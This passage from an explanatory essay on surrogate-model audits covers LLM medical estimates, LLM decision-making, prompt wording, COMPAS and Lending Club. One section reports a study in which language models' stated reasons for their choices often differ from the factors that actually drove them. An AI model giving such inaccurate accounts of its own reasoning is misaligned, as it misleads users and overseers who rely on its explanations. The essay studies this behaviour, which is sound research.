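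Small interactions can matter a good deal to an audit for discrimination. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic-sounding name lowered the rating by 0.026. But the penalty for inexperience was 0.071 smaller for profiles with these names, and a third of all profiles were inexperienced. This interaction alone adds about 0.024 to the name's average effect, nearly cancelling the 0.026 penalty. Randomisation keeps the effect of one attribute from being attributed to another, but the average still depends on the mix of cases, as it did with the squared court score. Here, the experimenter chose that mix.

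### A straight line through medical estimates

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one experiment, the team simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors, asked each model ten times for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and fitted a linear regression to the answers. The R squared was between 0.68 and 0.88.

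The true rule is clearly not linear, because the published coefficients for GPT-4 give a risk of about −11% for a healthy 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has typical readings. The coefficient for age, 0.78 percentage points a year, is an average slope over the simulated patients and could be far from the slope for a particular patient. The simulation also drew each input separately, so some patients are listed as not having diabetes but have blood sugar in the diabetic range. A model's answers about these implausible patients affect the coefficients as much as its answers about plausible ones.

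Han and colleagues argue that the surrogates' explanations are relevant because the surrogates predicted real cardiovascular events in British patients slightly better than two established scores did. The surrogates' R squared against the language model's own answers is more relevant to understanding the model, because accuracy in predicting real events is evidence about illness rather than about the model.

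A second experiment came closer to having a known answer to check against. The task was to estimate kidney function from age, sex, creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and race. A formula published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, an adjustment that medical societies have since abandoned. The team fitted a surrogate of the same form to the estimates.

| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate for the simulated patients |
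|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4 may have picked up the old formula's adjustment for race, but it was not simply calculating that formula, because its estimates were about 15% higher than the formula's on average. The formula is useful for comparison, but it can't serve as an answer key because nobody knows what rule the models follow. The multiplier of 1.153 is more certain because the simulation assigned race independently of everything else. It measures how much the word "Black" raised GPT-4's estimates on average.

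### Stated reasons and fitted reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four families of language model, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software tools that differed on four attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices gave a second answer for comparison. The attribute that contributes most towards the regression's predicted choice counts as the driver. For example, if efficacy has a coefficient of 0.8 and option A is two levels better on it, efficacy contributes 1.6 in A's favour.

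The regression predicted 80.4% of new choices, against 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. When the same problem came up again in a different layout or a repeated run, the two answers agreed only 73.3% of the time, which implies that no rule based on the attributes alone could have predicted more than about 85% of choices.

The attribute the model named matched the fitted driver in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches are near-ties, in which two attributes contributed almost equally. In a related comparison based on the model's actual choice, the named attribute and the fitted driver differed in 42% of the closest quarter of cases and 11% of the clearest quarter.

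Without instilled weights, a mismatch between the driver a model states and the one the regression fits could come from an error in either. Freedman and Toni therefore treat the regression as a reconstruction and "not as direct access to ground truth". They tried two more flexible surrogates, which usually picked the same driver as the regression. In 314 cases where the stated and fitted drivers differed, they also deleted one attribute from the description and asked the model again. Deleting the fitted driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and deleting the stated one changed it in 36%. On average, the regression was the better guide to what affected the choice, but the stated reason also carried some information. Models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label, and the regression rarely picked it either, so both passed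 this negative control.

A coefficient from such a regression has no natural unit. If all the coefficients double, the model has the same priorities but chooses more consistently. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore report only ratios, such as the weight on a missed diagnosis relative to a false alarm. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports changes in the probability of a choice, because raw coefficients can't be compared across models.

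### The wording is an input too

Unlike a hand-specified score, which takes numbers, a language model takes text, and anything in that text can affect its answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or invented cities, using 50 paraphrases of one question. The wording changed which features drove the choices. Sometimes the reason was clear. For example, asking which item to "select first" might favour names early in the alphabet. More often, the researchers could see no reason.

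Similarly, Hoffmann and colleagues found that skills and socio-demographic characteristics both had more influence when Gemini ranked candidates side by side than when it rated them one at a time. A small coefficient for a socio-demographic characteristic in the rating task therefore does not establish that its effect would be small when an employer asks for a ranking.

An auditor should at least randomise the order of the options, and can also randomise the wording along with the attributes. The result is then an average over wordings, which may not describe any single wording well. If the owner uses one fixed prompt, auditing that prompt is better.

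### From instilled weights to ordinary ones

Plunkett and colleagues also examined preferences that they had not instilled in the models. They gave the models 100 new decision-makers and estimated the weights for each from 100 choices. The correlation between the estimated weights and those the models stated was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After training on accurate reports of the instilled weights, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70.

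This is encouraging for self-report, but part of the gain may come from learning what the sign of a weight means. A model that strongly favors low prices might give price a weight of 80, meaning that price matters a lot, when the correct weight is −80. Training on correct examples would teach it the sign convention without improving its knowledge of its own choices. Comparing the sizes of the weights while ignoring their signs would help to separate this effect from better self-knowledge.

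The experiment does not test the surrogate on preferences that come from ordinary training, because such training leaves no list of weights to compare with the estimates. The surrogate's success on instilled weights carries over to ordinary preferences only if they have a similar form. Plunkett and colleagues generated their training choices from a weighted sum, which is the form the regression assumes.

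The evidence on ordinary preferences is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to each of seven models in each of four domains. These rankings predicted 94% of new choices, but the paper also reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of asking for the same value, such as the price a person would pay for each of two items and the payment that would make them willing to swap. It concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. If so, weights estimated by regression on one kind of question may not apply to another.

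In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to have chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments closely matched the targets. They also measured the default preferences of twelve models, which were all risk averse and mostly ranked investments consistently. But moving an option within the list, or adding a plainly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another, so a model may have a stable order of preference without having stable weights.

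A harder test would train a model to follow a rule that the regression cannot express. For example, testers could train it to give price twice as much weight when the item is second-hand, or when the question uses "recommend" instead of "choose", and then run the usual additive regression. They could then check whether the regression predicts new choices poorly enough to reveal that its coefficients are averages of two different rules.

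## Scores of unknown form: the COMPAS and Lending Club audits

After checking their method on the weapon and Chicago scores, Tan and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a score owned by Northpointe (now trading as equivant), and to the grade that the online lender Lending Club gives each loan. They did not know which inputs either score used or what kind of model produced it, so they could not check their results against a known form.

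### What the surrogates returned

The COMPAS file covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from 1 to 10. It has fewer than 7,000 records.

| Kind of surrogate | RMSE on COMPAS (scale 1–10) | RMSE on Lending Club (scale 2–36) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.11 ± 0.057 | 3.27 ± 0.037 |
| Additive | 2.01 ± 0.045 | 2.60 ± 0.049 |
| Additive with interactions | 2.00 ± 0.047 | 2.52 ± 0.051 |
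| Random forest | 2.02 ± 0.053 | 2.48 ± 0.033 |

All four surrogates approximated COMPAS about equally badly. If the scores are spread evenly over the ten values, their standard deviation is 2.9, and an RMSE of 2 means an R squared of only about 0.5. Rounding to whole numbers would cause a typical error of 0.3, so it explains almost none of the surrogates' error.

The additive surrogate and the outcome model showed similar effects for the number of prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. For defendants aged 18 and 19, the surrogate predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted close to its highest risk. The two models also differed for people over 70. The surrogate raised predicted risk for black defendants and lowered it for white defendants by more than the outcomes warranted. Sex had opposite effects in the two models, and the surrogate predicted too much risk for women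 and too little for men.

Tan and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. COMPAS may be deliberately simple at extreme ages, it may lack interactions that matter for the young, or it may use inputs that are missing from the file. The data are also sparse at these ages, with only 0.5% of the records (fewer than 35 people) for defendants over 70 and 3% for those between 18 and 20.

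### Too few records or too few inputs

A surrogate can copy a score badly because it has too few training records. To test this, Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people from ProPublica's data who had COMPAS scores but no recorded outcomes, which a surrogate doesn't need. The RMSE fell only from 2.0 to 1.98. They then removed records a thousand at a time, and the RMSE was still just 2.1 with 1,000 left. More records of the same kind would evidently not have helped much.

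The remaining explanations are missing inputs and errors in the data. The missing-input test points to missing inputs, because the surrogate and the outcome model tended to err on the same people. The Pearson correlation between their errors had a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.13, and the other two measures gave similar results. An interaction that both models lacked could also produce such a correlation, but allowing interactions hardly improved the surrogate, and the random forest was hardly better either.

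Northpointe's guide for practitioners supports the test's result. It gives no weights, but it lists the questionnaire items behind each part of the score, and many of them are missing from the file, including all those on work, education and drug use. This is only one success, and it depends on the guide being accurate. Nobody has measured the test's power.

### Lending Club

The Lending Club audit used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had already matured, so the file showed which borrowers had defaulted. The additive surrogate's squared error was 37% lower than the linear one's, so at least one input probably has a curved effect. The test for missing inputs found none, with a Pearson interval of 0.00 to 0.03. As with the weapon score, this result does not rule out a missing input that is only weakly related to defaults.

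Tan and colleagues highlight an interaction in which having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This interaction was much weaker in the surrogate than in the outcome model. They suggest that Lending Club updated its model cautiously as conditions changed. But the outcome model learned from defaults that had not yet happened when Lending Club graded the loans, so a lender that used all the information available in 2007 could still have shown the same gap.

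### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica fitted its own surrogate to COMPAS in 2016, and much of the later dispute concerns that model. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants that predicts whether a score was medium or high (5 to 10) rather than low. The coefficient for black defendants, compared with white defendants, was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069.

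Being black multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.6, which ProPublica reported as black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score. The 45% figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, whose chance rises from 18% to 26%. The percentage increase would be smaller for someone whose chance was already high.

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that ProPublica handled age wrongly. ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45) and treated everyone within a group alike. If scores fall with age inside a group, and black defendants in it are younger on average, the estimated effect of race will include some of the effect of age. A 2018 version of the paper described the mistake as assuming linearity in age, but the published version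 corrects this.

### Reading a curve off the lowest scores

To find out how COMPAS depends on age, Rudin and colleagues avoided averages, which missing inputs can distort, and looked at the lowest scores instead. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the raw scores, which COMPAS calculates before ranking people from 1 to 10 against a local population.
2. From Northpointe's guide, they took the general form of the score. It is a sum of terms for current age, age at first arrest and several subscales, each of which combines a number of questionnaire items. Only the two age terms can lower the score.
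3. They assumed that at most ages the file contains somebody with no earlier arrest and the lowest possible value on every subscale. Nobody of that age can have a lower score.
4. They plotted raw scores against age and traced the lower edge. If the score fell in a straight line with age, as the guide indicates, the edge would be straight, but it was bent. They fitted joined straight lines to about 100 people on the edge, after discarding a handful whose recorded ages looked wrong.
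5. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, first with and without age, then with and without race.

The court's score of $3P + A + B$ shows why the lower edge can succeed where a surrogate fails. When breaches of bail (B) were withheld, a least-squares surrogate gave the group marker a false weight of 0.3. But if every combination of prior conviction, age band and group includes somebody who has never breached bail, the lowest score in each combination is $3P + A$ for both members and non-members, so the marker correctly gets a weight of zero.

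The method also relies on a few extreme data points, so one wrong entry can move the edge. It fails if some combination contains nobody with a clean record, and it requires the score to be additive.

| Raw score | Age range | Change per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violent reoffending | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
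| | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| | Over 48 | −0.026 |

On this reconstruction, a year of age changes the violent score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. ProPublica's age groups hide much of the effect of age. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle group, but the curve gives a 27-year-old about 0.34 points more on the general score than a 33-year-old.

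The lower edge gives only the sum of the two age terms. Everyone on it was first arrested at their current age, so the edge at age $a$ is $f(a)+g(a)$, where $f$ is the term for current age and $g$ the term for age at first arrest. Subtracting it from the score of someone aged $a$ who was first arrested at age $b$ leaves $g(b)-g(a)$ in the remainder, along with the subscales. Rudin and colleagues looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not find one, but this gives little reassurance because the rest of the remainder is poorly explained.

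Their curve also conflicts with Tan and colleagues' surrogate, which gave 18- and 19-year-old defendants low risk. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) summarises a third reconstruction, by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, in which violent scores fall sharply from 18 to 30 and age accounts for roughly 60% of the score. For the youngest defendants, the lower edge may be the better guide to the formula. If 18-year-olds seldom give the answers on drugs or work that raise other people's scores, a surrogate without those answers will lower the curve at that age, even if the formula gives 18-year-olds the most points for age.

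### How much race adds

Rudin and colleagues compared how well four kinds of model predicted the remainder of the general score with and without race.

| Kind of model | RMSE without race | RMSE with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

The gains were similarly small for the violent score. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS need not depend on race, except indirectly through age and criminal record. They also propose a stronger hypothesis, that any remaining dependence on race is weak at most.

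The table supports the first claim better than the second. An input can have a sizeable weight and still reduce the RMSE only slightly. If race is treated as one yes-or-no input that applies to half the defendants and is unrelated to the other inputs, the reductions in the table correspond to a weight of 0.20 to 0.25 raw points. The score of a defendant under 33 would rise by the same amount if they were about four years younger. If race overlaps with the other inputs, the same reductions imply a larger weight. Such a weight could come entirely from missing answers, so it does not contradict the first claim, but it is not obviously weak.

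The age groups also cannot explain everything that surrogates have found about race. Tan and colleagues fitted a free curve for age, and race still had a larger effect on the scores than on the outcomes. Rudin and colleagues raise a different objection to that analysis. They argue that the file is missing too many inputs for any surrogate to be trusted.

Age does account for part of another racial gap that ProPublica reported. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

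### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. Rudin and colleagues quote and answer them in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

On age, Jackson and Mendoza called the guide's equation "a clearly informal description" and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. They came close to conceding that the score depends nonlinearly on age, but they did not publish the curve. Rudin and colleagues answered that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation literally.

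Rudin and colleagues first found that COMPAS scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which they had measured by counting charges. In the company's correction, Jackson and Mendoza said that COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues recounted, the general score showed a somewhat clearer lower edge, so the apparent weakness was at least partly due to an error in their inputs. They now think cleaner data may make it possible to recover the effect of criminal history.

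| Claim | Where the exchange left it |
|---|---|
| Age has a curved effect | Nearly conceded, but the curve is unpublished |
| The scores depend only weakly on criminal history | Weakened by the switch from charges to arrests |
| Age at first arrest has no visible effect | Disputed |
| COMPAS needs 137 inputs | Denied for the risk scores |
| Race matters only through age and criminal history | Open |

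The number of inputs remains unclear. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different article, states that the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items serve to assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 items. They read the guide as giving each score five terms (three subscales and two for age), which also differs from equivant's count of six. As with the Chicago list, the owner's descriptions are an uncertain standard for checking an audit's results.

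The other five commentaries were mostly about how courts should use risk scores. In the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, Brandon Garrett welcomed the partial reconstruction. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency matters but argued that a simple public formula is not enough, because risk is only one part of a decision. These points do not bear on whether the reconstruction is correct.

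### COMPAS beside the weapon score

Almost everything that made the weapon test easy was absent from the COMPAS audit.

| Condition | Weapon score | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All 3 in the file | 4 of 26 subscale items for the general score, 11 of 26 for the violent score |
| Form of the rule | Sum of three yes-or-no inputs | Sum of subscales and probably curved age terms, then a ranking from 1 to 10 |
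| Source of the inputs | The form used to calculate the score | Court and jail records matched to the scores afterwards |
| Records | 126,457 | Fewer than 7,000 |
| Lowest RMSE | 0.00 on a scale of 0–5 | 2.00 on a scale of 1–10 |

The item counts come from Rudin and colleagues, who added probation records to ProPublica's data, so Tan and colleagues may have had fewer items.

The form of the rule is probably the least serious difference. An additive surrogate can fit a curve for age, and the random forest, which can fit almost any shape, did no better. Changing the number of records also had little effect.

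Noise is harder to judge. COMPAS is a computer program, so the same answers should always give the same score, but the people who enter the answers can make mistakes. Rudin and colleagues use a 1% error rate as an illustration. At that rate, about 23% of defendants would have at least one error among the 26 items used for the violent score. Unlike an officer's mistake in the weapon test, a data-entry mistake would change the score but not the court records that the auditor uses.

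The auditor's records also contain mistakes. ProPublica matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low violent scores, including one with 22 arrests and the lowest possible score, and suspect that someone entered the wrong data into COMPAS. A wrong match in ProPublica's file could produce the same pattern. But even if every mismatch caused an error of four points, mismatches would account for only about 15% of the surrogate's squared error, so missing inputs remain the most likely main cause.

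### Why the weight on race cannot be read as a coefficient

An auditor cannot read weights fitted to the COMPAS file as parts of the formula, although Tan and colleagues could do so in the weapon test. ProPublica's regression provides direct evidence of this. One of its inputs is whether the person was arrested again in the two years after the score. COMPAS could not have used that information, so a surrogate with all the right inputs would give it a weight of zero. In ProPublica's regression its coefficient was 0.686, larger than the 0.477 for being black. In the regression for the violent score, the figures were 0.934 and 0.659.

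Later arrests presumably get this weight because they correlate with information that COMPAS had and the file lacks, such as a person's answers about work or drugs. The crude age groups may also contribute. A high score might also have affected later arrests, for instance by keeping someone in jail, but later arrests would still not be an input to the score.

Sex is a second, less certain control. It is not among the terms that Rudin and colleagues took from the guide, and Broward County did not use the version of COMPAS that Northpointe offers for women. But in ProPublica's regressions, being female had a coefficient of 0.221 for the general score and −0.729 for the violent score. If neither formula uses sex, both coefficients come from variables that the regressions omitted or modelled badly.

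Race is not among those terms either. Its weight in a surrogate therefore combines any direct effect of race on the score with the effects of all missing answers that differ between black and white defendants of the same recorded age and criminal history. The direct effect is zero if the guide is complete. An auditor cannot separate the direct effect from the effects of the missing answers using the data, so even a weight of zero would not have ruled out a direct effect.

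The weight still describes a real difference in scores between people with the same recorded inputs. Because both of their models lack the same inputs, Tan and colleagues' comparison with outcomes also suggests that this score difference is larger than the difference in later arrests among similar people, whichever questions produced the score difference. This does not mean that COMPAS overstates black defendants' risk at a given score, since ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. Both findings can be true because Tan and colleagues compare people with the same recorded inputs, while ProPublica compares people in the same risk category. Both also rely on arrests, which may reflect discrimination.

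### From known scores to real ones

Tan and colleagues' four audits offer a small test of whether results on a known score carry over to real ones. On the weapon score, the linear surrogate had the lowest error and the random forest the highest. On all three real scores, the linear surrogate had the highest error, so an auditor who had chosen a surrogate by its fidelity on the weapon score would have chosen the worst one for each real score. The random forest had the lowest error on the Chicago and Lending Club scores and nearly tied for the lowest on COMPAS.

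The differences on the weapon score were tiny, so the ranking there was a weak guide. The comparison also covers only fidelity, because nobody outside the company can check the coefficients of COMPAS. Real audits also differ in that an owner who expects an audit may behave differently during it.

An agency that uses COMPAS could run a closer test of the audit methods, since Jackson and Mendoza say that every such agency already has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. The agency could write a score with the same terms as COMPAS, weights it chooses and no term for race, and calculate it from complete questionnaires. It would then fit a surrogate to that score using only the inputs in ProPublica's file, plus race. Any weight on race beyond sampling error would come from the missing answers or the surrogate's misfit. The size of that weight would show how much of the weight on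 race in the real audits could have the same origin.
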